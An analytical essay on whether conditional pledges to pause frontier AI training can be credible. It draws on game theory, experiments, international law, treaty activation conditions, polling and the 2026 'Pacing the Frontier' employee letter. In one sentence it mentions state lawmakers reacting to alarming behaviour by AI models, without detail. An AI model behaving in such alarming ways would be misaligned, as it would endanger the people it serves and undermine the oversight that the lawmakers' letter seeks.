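A government can say it will stop training frontier AI if its rivals stop, and not mean it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Some climate offers made after Copenhagen came close to that, and other governments had to guess which were serious.

### Two hunters and a promise

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise can give the listener no information even when keeping it would suit everybody. Farrell and Rabin retell his example in *Cheap Talk* (1996) with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each must decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

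| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope both do best if they hunt stag together. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so Calliope should risk it only if she thinks Artemis is at least 87.5 percent likely to turn up. Suppose Artemis promises that she will. If she means it, she wants Calliope to hunt stag too, because she gets 9 with Calliope and 0 alone. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to go after the stag, because having the rabbits to herself is worth 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

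Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests for a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

They see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Ignoring what people say is always logically consistent, but few of us do it. We start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want us to believe them. The payoffs also give this view some support, because if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her word and only 8 by breaking it.

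That reply works only for governments in the hunters' position, those that would pause if they were sure the others would too. A government that would rather keep training while the others stop is in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Its promise to cooperate fails both tests.

A conditional promise can still be cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin imagine two companies that dominate a market. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If they compete year after year, both can gain from keeping the bargain, since cheating would end it. But a company that planned to cheat would make the same offer, hoping for one good year while its rival held back. They add that the offer would become self-signalling, attractive only to a company that meant to keep it, if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off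 than if there had never been a bargain. A pause that merely collapses when a state cheats doesn't punish that state enough, because it keeps its head start.

### Do people keep such promises?

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's argument on 162 people in Barcelona, mostly students. They played games like the stag hunt in pairs, and in each round one player could tell the other in writing which option he intended to choose. Senders announced the cooperative option 315 times out of 330. After such a message, senders kept their word 94 percent of the time, and receivers trusted them just as often. Without messages, players chose the cooperative option only 35 percent of the time.

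Charness then had senders choose their own move before writing the message instead of after, and both players knew this. After a cooperative message, players cooperated only 52 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the results without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma with messages, players promised to cooperate 80 percent of the time but defected 90 percent of the time.

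Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found much more support for Aumann. Their 160 volunteers in Manchester played one of two games, and in some sessions both players announced their intentions at the same time. In the first game, the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to choose it had no reason to mislead the other. Messages raised the share of pairs who reached the best outcome from 2 to 70 percent. In the second game, which had Aumann's structure, the share rose only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. Even after both players had announced the cooperative option, fewer than half chose it.

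It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree. Cooperating was exactly as risky in Clark and colleagues' Manchester game as in one of Charness's three versions, but Charness let one player speak, while Clark and colleagues had both speak at once. *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that players regularly reach the efficient outcome when they communicate first, which is closer to Charness's result.

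A government's pledge should therefore count for more if the government makes it before deciding what to do. A government that has already paid for next year's training runs is like the sender who filled in his choice before writing the message.

### When an empty pledge is free

Suppose that one state in the ten-state example would lose 10 overall from a pause by all ten, but would gain goodwill worth 1 by pledging to pause if the other nine do. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they will, its expected loss from pledging is 0.5, which is less than the goodwill is worth, so it pledges. If it is sure that one of the nine will refuse, it expects to lose nothing by pledging.

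The state might also plan to break its word. Suppose that the others would notice at once and resume training, so that it gained nothing by cheating, and that it would lose 2 in trust. It would rather lose 2 than 10, so it would pledge unless it thought the condition was more than 50 percent likely to be met. If it could cheat in secret, it would pledge eagerly.

With cheating visible, a government that does not want a pause will stay silent only if

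goodwill < cost of signing + (chance that the condition is met × loss once it is met)

Any of the three quantities on the right can make a pledge informative, but a signing cost can't do so alone. If the condition has a 5 percent chance of being met, the unwilling state values its pledge at 0.9, the goodwill minus 5 percent of 2. A state that would get 20 from a joint pause values its pledge at 2, so a signing cost of 1 would deter only the unwilling state. If the condition were impossible, both pledges would be worth 1, and any signing cost would deter both states or neither. A government that wants others to believe its pledge therefore has to choose a condition that they could meet.

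### Audience costs and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops, which makes a pledge more expensive to sign.

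Audience costs, the punishment leaders face at home for backing down from a public commitment, may do little to make a pause pledge credible. In theory a speech is enough to create them, but *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) found hardly any in international crises since 1945. Leaders usually avoided threats that would commit them and preferred vague warnings that left room for retreat. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent, and no public that disliked a threat punished a leader for failing to carry it out. The authoritarian governments being threatened also did not see that audience costs were supposed to make the threats credible.

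Defenders of the theory explain the lack of cases by arguing that if leaders expect voters to punish bluffs, they will rarely bluff, so the punishment will rarely appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard tried to address this problem by tracing how leaders reasoned during crises. They agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy.

A pledge to pause is a promise of restraint, whereas these crises involved threats of force. In a 2015 survey experiment, Jack Levy and three colleagues compared presidents who threatened to enter a conflict and then stayed out with presidents who promised to stay out and then went in. Both lost support, but those who broke a promise of restraint lost less. An American president who resumed AI training after promising to pause would resemble the second group, and might lose almost no support if voters thought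 China was about to take the lead.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders rarely want their hands tied. He says a state that could not back out might be dragged into the wrong war, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 has therefore been worded flexibly enough to let its members stay out of a war. He argues that states prefer to sink costs, which adds credibility and leaves them free to change course. Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war, and says the balance between credibility and flexibility may differ elsewhere. But a government considering an AI pause has a similar fear, because it could be bound while a rival cheats.

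Sunk costs suit a pause better. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that they work because a resolved state pays a cost that an unresolved one probably would not. Before any treaty binds it, a government could install monitoring equipment in its data centres, let foreign inspectors test the equipment, or set aside money to compensate its AI companies. Monitoring equipment is also useful as a signal because it is worth much more to a government that expects to take part in a pause than to one that hopes the pause will fail.

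Stopping first is the largest sacrifice a state can make up front to back its pledge, but outsiders still have to judge how much the state gave up. The Reagan administration thought Gorbachev had given up little by halting nuclear tests in 1985.

### Declarations that bind in law

A government can create a legal obligation merely by announcing one. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above the Pacific atoll of Mururoa, and Australia asked the Court to stop the tests. In 1974, the French president and ministers said publicly that the tests would move underground after that summer's series. Australia's attorney-general told the judges that July that a presidential statement of 8 June was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

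In December, the Court decided by nine votes to six that France had bound itself. It held that a public declaration creates an obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if other states don't accept it or offer anything in return. Australia therefore already had what it had asked for, and the case was over.

France kept the promise, but this is weak evidence that the law constrained it. France had refused to appear before the International Court of Justice and, according to the Court, had carried out two more series of tests after the judges ordered it in 1973 to avoid fallout on Australian territory. By late 1974 it could test underground, so it gave up little. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its 1974 case against France. The Court refused because the earlier judgment covered only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a state that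 promised to stop large training runs might keep improving its models by a method the promise did not cover.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, turned this and later cases into ten guiding principles. Several of them matter for a pause pledge:

- A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state by virtue of their office. Other officials can do so only within their own field and with authority.
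- The declaration must be "clear and specific", and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.
- It creates no obligations for other states unless they clearly accept them.
- The state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's own terms, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The preference for narrow readings is a problem for conditional pledges. If a state promises to pause once others make "comparable" efforts, any doubt about what counts as comparable favours the state that wants to keep training.

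Mali's president once told a journalist that his country would accept an African mediation commission's findings on its border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that this statement did not bind Mali, because two countries that want to commit themselves to each other normally sign an agreement, and these two had not. Judges could apply the same reasoning to "we will pause if you pause" and treat it as an offer to negotiate. A government that wants its declaration to bind would have to say so explicitly.

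### After the signature, before the treaty

States that do sign an agreement may wait years for it to enter into force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that its entry into force is not "unduly delayed". China has joined the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

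Article 18 does not put the whole treaty into effect early. If it did, an activation condition would be pointless. Under a pause treaty that needed five ratifications, the first four states could probably continue ordinary training, since the treaty would be written on the assumption that they do. Rushing to train a model far above the agreed limit just before the deadline would be harder to defend.

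The duty can still matter politically. After the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration told other governments that it would continue to respect its obligations as a signatory. But the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. For states that have ratified it, the argument that the delay has become undue gets stronger every year. An activation condition that is very hard to meet therefore weakens the interim duty too.

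Leaving is also easy. The United States signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in December 2000. In May 2002 it notified the UN that it did not intend to join the treaty and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

### Laws that wait for a fact

A legislature can write the condition into domestic law, so that a halt starts when an official finds that others have stopped. Congress passed a similar law in 1810, when Britain and France were at war and both were interfering with American ships. If either country stopped and the president proclaimed it, the United States would cut off trade with the other unless that country also stopped within three months.

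Napoleon's foreign minister announced that France had revoked its decrees, and President James Madison proclaimed this in November 1810. Trade with Britain became illegal again the following February. Officials seized a cargo from Liverpool that had reached New Orleans on the *Aurora*, and the cargo's owner argued that Congress could not let a presidential proclamation revive a law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law conditionally.

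The Court went further in *Field v. Clark* (1892). A tariff law of 1890 exempted sugar, coffee and some other goods from duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose tariffs on American goods he considered unreasonable. The Court held that the president was only determining whether the condition Congress had set for the suspension had been met, not making law.

Congress could make an American conditional pledge more believable by passing a law that halts training above a set limit from the day the president certifies that China has stopped. If China stopped, it would not have to wait for Congress to vote.

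The weak point of a conditional pledge is the official finding that the condition has been met. French ships went on seizing American vessels after Madison proclaimed that France had met Congress's condition, and historians still argue about whether Napoleon fooled him. Conversely, a president who did not want to pause could refuse to find that China had stopped, even if it had. Congress could assign the finding to an independent body, like Australia's climate authority, and set a deadline for it.

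Congress can also repeal the law, because no legislature can bind the next one. In 1894 it abolished the tariff provision that *Field v. Clark* had upheld two years earlier. But repeal normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, which takes time and gives other countries some warning. A law offers less reassurance where one party controls the legislature, as in China.

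### What it costs to take a pledge back

| Form of pledge | How a government gets out of it | Main cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's remark | Says something different | Embarrassment, and perhaps votes if the public wanted a pause |
| Declaration meant to bind | Revokes it, usually citing changed circumstances | Other states can call this arbitrary, but can sue only if a court has jurisdiction |
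| Law triggered by a finding | Repeals it, or avoids making the finding | A public fight in the legislature, or criticism for ignoring the evidence |
| Signed treaty | Gives notice that it will not join | Diplomatic criticism |
| Ratified treaty not yet in force | Withdraws its ratification | Diplomatic criticism, and often a vote at home |
| Ratified treaty in force | Gives notice and waits as the treaty requires, or breaks it | Lost trust in its other promises, and other parties may stop complying |

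The commitments in the table do not get steadily harder to undo from top to bottom. A domestic law can be harder to undo than a signature on a treaty. Joining a treaty can also be much harder than leaving it. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate.

Until its activation condition is met, a ratified treaty is also easier to leave than its formality suggests. Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000. In 2023, its parliament took less than a month to approve a law revoking the ratification, and Putin signed it on 2 November. Russia said it was only matching the United States, which had never ratified.

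## Can conditional pledges reveal support that people keep hidden?

Others may still learn something new from a pledge that its maker can easily withdraw. Suppose most of the people who build frontier AI would privately like a slowdown, but each assumes that few colleagues agree. A slowdown could become possible without anyone changing their mind, if they found out about one another. A conditional pledge might help, since a person can sign it before knowing whether anyone else will.

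### Why support can be larger than it looks

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants because of social pressure, an idea he developed in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who loathed their governments kept quiet or even applauded them, so others who felt the same way thought they were a small minority. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

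Staff at AI companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

People can also underestimate support that nobody is hiding. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent said yes, but on average they guessed that only 43 percent of people in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. Social scientists call this kind of misperception pluralistic ignorance.

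People who thought more of their compatriots were willing to pay were more likely to be willing themselves, by about 0.46 percentage points for each extra point. If the belief causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error could raise willingness by about 12 points. But generous people may assume that others are like them. Saying yes to an interviewer is also free, so some of the 69 percent might never pay, and the error may be smaller than it looks. Still, in a separate American sample, people who said yes gave over 40 percent more to a climate charity than the rest, so the answers do reflect some real willingness.

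Asking people whether they support an AI pause can hide conditional support. Someone who would back a pause only if China joined cannot accurately answer yes or no. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that critics keep treating supporters of a joint pause as if they wanted their own country to stop alone. A conditional pledge lets people with conditional views state their position accurately.

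### How one person can stop a cascade

People who know what they want may still wait for others to act first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number or share of others who must join in before that person does. In his main example, a riot, radicals have low thresholds, and instigators have a threshold of zero, so they will riot even if nobody else does.

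Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1. An onlooker would conclude that the second crowd was peaceful, although it was almost as ready to riot as the first.

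Real crowds are probably less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. In the second crowd, if either person with threshold 2 joins on impulse, the other follows and the riot spreads to everyone. Macy and Evtushenko also looked at how collective action can succeed in groups with little interest in it, so a cascade doesn't prove that support was there all along.

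Some campaigners hope that agreement to pause AI will spread from one group to the next. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. If any of these steps fails, the later ones may never be tried.

Conditional pledges can work even when a gap in the thresholds would stop people from joining one after another. Suppose everybody in the second crowd writes their threshold on a card, and an organiser looks for the largest group whose conditions are all met, as in the mechanism that Reischmann and Oechssler designed. The organiser finds all 100, because each would have 99 companions and nobody asked for more. But this works only if the person who left the gap is cautious. If that person refuses on any terms, the other 99 have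 98 companions each, so the one who asked for 99 drops out. That leaves too few for the one who asked for 98, and so on until only the instigator remains.

### Sealed pledges and public counts

The cards also protect the people who fill them in, if the organiser keeps them private. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed this kind of protection in a 2012 article, *Information Escrows*. In an information escrow, people give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. A victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint to be forwarded only if someone else complains about the same person, so that neither victim has to accuse the harasser alone.

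A campaign for a pause could seal its pledges in the same way, but outsiders would learn less if it failed. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear about a pledge that needs 200 signatures, and 150 sign. If the pledges are sealed and the organiser announces only that the drive fell short, outsiders cannot tell whether 150 people signed or none did. A public count would show the 150 signatures, which might surprise a researcher who had expected five, and the organiser could try again with a lower target.

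But a public count can damage a campaign. If it stands at four after a month, people who would have joined a group of 200 will probably decide the cause is hopeless, much as the students at Purdue held back when pledges started slowly. A final count of 150 also lets an opponent point out that 850 people did not sign, whatever their reasons. An organiser could reduce both problems by keeping the count secret until a deadline and then publishing the total without names.

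### The researchers' walkout

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed combining the two methods for staff at AI companies. Each signer would stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. Signers might take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety work. The post does not set K or N, and it suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

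The organisers would check each signer's real name and employer but publish the names only once the condition was met. Until then, a website would show a running count for each lab under a placeholder name such as "Org. A". The public could see how many researchers were willing to take a personal risk, and signers could see how close the walkout was. The author could not lead the project and offered the idea to anyone who wanted it.

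Secrecy is essential to the scheme because signers could lose their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers may face consequences beyond unemployment. The author knows of no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab without the lab finding out.

Counting each lab separately is a bigger weakness. If 1,000 people signed at the other six labs and nobody signed at DeepSeek, nothing would happen. Signing would then carry as little risk as any pledge with a hopeless condition, so a high count might show little willingness to make sacrifices. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make each signature riskier and therefore more informative, but the walkout would slow only one side of the race.

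The author argues that even a failed pledge would help, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. An opponent could just as easily say it shows that the people who know AI best are not worried. Low numbers would not show which of them is right, because researchers might stay away out of fear for their visas, distrust of the website or a belief that their own work is harmless.

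### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two months later, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies did sign a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

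The signatories made no promise, conditional or otherwise. The Decoder noted that they were asking for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still took the letter as strong evidence of more support than he had expected, and he reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic partly because of it. He also quotes an outside tally from the first evening, which divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

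| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are hard to interpret. The totals include many people who do not build models, and some staff may not have heard of the letter by then. Signing was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. For someone at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, signing may even have been the comfortable choice, so preference falsification could have inflated the count.

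Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July. Their caution over such a mild request suggests that a pledge to stop work would need to give signers much stronger protection.

The wording also attracted signatories who want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who also signed was "not in favor of stopping". Thezvi praises the letter for leaving the scale of the danger vague so that more people could sign, but the vagueness also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Readers cannot tell how many of the 1,200 signatories would support a pause if China joined one.

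In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws sent a letter urging the labs to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). The employees may have made it easier for the lawmakers to ask, but the lawmakers also had alarming behaviour by AI models to react to.

### Is it enough to communicate a position?

During Trazzi's hunger strike, a critic argued online that the promise Trazzi wanted from Google DeepMind would help only by communicating the company's position. The critic said the commitment itself would have no effect, because the other companies would almost certainly not agree to halt unless the US government made them. The critic thought the strikers should ask companies to ask the government to stop everyone.

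No company's condition has been met, so the critic has been right about the commitment so far. But a company's stated position can matter even if nobody stops training. Suppose three companies would each accept a government-imposed pause, but none asks for one because each believes the other two would lobby against it. If one says publicly that it would stop if the others did, the other two may lobby differently. This works only if they had underestimated its willingness and an unwilling company would have been less likely to say the same thing.

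The July letter is close to what the critic recommended, because the signatories addressed the government and not their rivals. Two companies endorsed it within about a day, which counts in the critic's favour. But the letter doesn't cover whether a company would stop if the others did, which is what Trazzi wanted to know. Campaigners could ask companies to endorse a letter like this and also to answer Trazzi's question.

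### Polls with and without China

Members of the public have less to fear from a pollster than employees have from their managers, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of Americans favoured a temporary pause on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, until there were stronger regulations. The question did not mention other countries. In a survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

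Some of that support reflects a wish for any kind of regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21.

Mentioning China reduces support for restraint but does not eliminate it. The advocacy group America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few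 Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

In a Fox News (2026) poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans said it should act independently. An American government that pledged to join an international pause might therefore lose some voters who favor a pause but oppose coordinating with other countries.

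None of these questions is about whether people would support a halt if China verifiably halted too. A pollster could ask half of a sample that question and the other half about a halt by the United States alone. The difference in support would show how much of the opposition comes from a fear of stopping alone.

### Why governments are different

A poll reported in the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) found that 64 percent of Americans hold this view, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough, and that perceptions of this harm are rising. It also accepts that greater concern among researchers and voters may not change government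 policy.

If a leader blames China for the AI race, others can test that explanation. If China offered a joint pause with adequate inspections and the leader still refused, others would have more reason to suspect a different motive. But the leader might accept as a bluff, or refuse only to get better terms.

Governments that hide their views risk their bargaining position if someone finds out, whereas researchers risk their jobs. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan publicly demanded battleship tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions and learned that it would settle for 60 percent if it had to. The American delegates held firm, and Japan accepted 60. A government that privately admits it would pause on certain terms could lose leverage in the same way, so its officials have good reason to sound more reluctant than they are,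 even in private.

Sealed pledges also work less well in small groups. Suppose the United States and China each gave a mediator a sealed answer about a joint pause, and the mediator made an announcement only if both said yes. If the United States said yes and heard no announcement, it would know that China had said no. In a group of ten, a state that said yes would learn only that at least one of the other nine had refused. With two states, either could also submit a false yes to find out what the other wanted, unless two yeses immediately bound them both.

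A survey of experts might reveal some agreement without committing any government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they take seriously and which remedies look promising. It predicts that the answers will be contradictory and show no clear majority, but that they may also reveal "unexpected commonalities" across borders.

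Experts in either country may fear giving an answer that their government or employer dislikes. Pollsters can partly address this with randomised response, a method that goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician Stanley Warner. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes incriminates nobody, because the coin may have landed heads. If 65 percent say yes, about 50 points come from people whose coin landed heads, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent support the proposal.

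## Who, and how many, must join before the pause binds?

The states that might sign a pause are very unequal, unlike the ten states in the earlier example. If the United States stays out, most frontier training continues no matter who else joins. Negotiators faced similar inequality in earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases, and they used four main kinds of activation condition.

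| Condition | Treaty | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 50 ratifications | In force since 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Count plus share | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force on schedule in January 1989 |
| Count plus share | Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55 percent of emissions | In force within a year |
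| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 listed states | Not in force |
| Full membership, which each state may waive | Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | Every state in the region, and several outside it | Bound willing states early and the last one in 2002 |

### Counting states and counting shares

A threshold that only counts ratifications is easy to apply. But 50 states that have never trained a frontier model could bring a pause treaty into force, just as 50 states without nuclear weapons brought the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons into force.

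A threshold that only counts members can still put pressure on the states whose membership matters most. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and reached that number in October 1996 without the United States or Russia, which had the largest stockpiles. It was then set to enter into force on 29 April 1997. States outside the convention on that day would have no seat on its governing council and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. The US Senate approved it on 24 April, and Russia ratified in November. The deadline worked because staying out brought disadvantages, whereas a state that stays out of an AI pause gains a lead unless the treaty penalises outsiders.

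A share requirement gives more weight to the states that cause more of the problem. Under the Paris Agreement, a small island state counts as much as China towards the required 55 parties but adds almost nothing to the required 55 percent of emissions. China and the United States, with about 38 percent of emissions between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later. Without them, it would have needed states with almost 90 percent of the remaining emissions to join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counted only industrialised countries' emissions towards its share, so once the United States had refused to join, Russia could decide whether the protocol entered into force.

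Share rules also need figures that everyone accepts. The Montreal Protocol used consumption in 1986, so no state could change its weight after the negotiations. The Paris table used each country's latest official report. China's dated from 2005 and put its share of emissions at about 20 percent, well below its actual share by 2016. The outdated figure did no harm because China joined anyway.

### The list that has waited thirty years

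According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it, and those states are the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Some negotiators wanted to ensure the treaty could not start without India, Pakistan and Israel. A list based on reactors included all three without appearing to single them out, but it also gave a veto to countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a research reactor and no weapons programme. India objected to being on the list and has never signed.

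The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty had 179 parties by September 2026, after Tonga joined in August. Tonga's accession did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44 listed states that must all ratify first. Nine of those states are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Indonesia was the most recent listed state to ratify, in February 2012, as Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) noted.

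The long wait for the treaty to enter into force has done less damage than one might expect. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear explosions, partly because the main nuclear powers had stopped for their own reasons. But according to Kommersant, the delay means that nobody can use the treaty's on-site inspections and states have no legal duty to share data from their monitoring stations. A pause in AI training would suffer more from these gaps in verification, because a secret training run is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion.

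A treaty can take effect quickly if only a few named states must ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 required only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it entered into force two months after they signed it. But France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the same three states and 40 others, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after opening for signature.

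### Letting each state waive the condition

The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its full condition for taking effect was even harder to meet than the test-ban treaty's. Every state in the region had to ratify and accept international inspections, and all outside powers with territories there and all states with nuclear weapons had to accept protocols. But any state could waive all or part of this condition for itself when it ratified.

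Mexico waived the Treaty of Tlatelolco's conditions for entry into force in 1967. By 1969 the treaty bound eleven states that had waived them, enough to set up its agency. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither was bound until it waived the conditions in 1994. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002. Cautious governments could therefore ratify without taking on the obligations, and the others did not have to wait for them.

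In an AI pause, a state with no frontier developer would give up little by making a full waiver, while the United States or China would give up much more. A partial waiver is more interesting because it lets each state choose which others must join before it is bound. France might pause once the United States and China had, while China might require only the United States. Each state would in effect name its own threshold, as in Reischmann and Oechssler's mechanism.

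### What a stricter condition costs

Suppose ten states each have a 0.9 chance of joining a pause, independently of one another. The chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while the chance that at least eight join is 0.93. If those who join must also include two particular states, the chance falls to 0.78. This is the chance that both of those states join (0.81) multiplied by the chance that at least six of the other eight do (0.96).

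Requiring those two states therefore lowers the chance of success from 0.93 to 0.78, and requiring all ten lowers it to 0.35. Longer lists of required states reduce the chance much further. If each of the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty had had an independent 0.9 chance of doing so, the treaty would have had about a 1 percent chance of entering into force. For the treaty to have had an even chance, each state would have needed a chance of more than 98 percent.

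These figures make the plain count look better than it is, because the states that matter most are often the least willing to join. Suppose the two essential states each have only a 0.5 chance of joining, while the other eight remain at 0.9. At least eight still join with a probability of 0.75, but in about two-thirds of those cases at least one essential state is missing, so the treaty enters into force while frontier training continues. A rule that also requires both essential states takes effect only 24 percent of the time, but frontier training pauses when it does.

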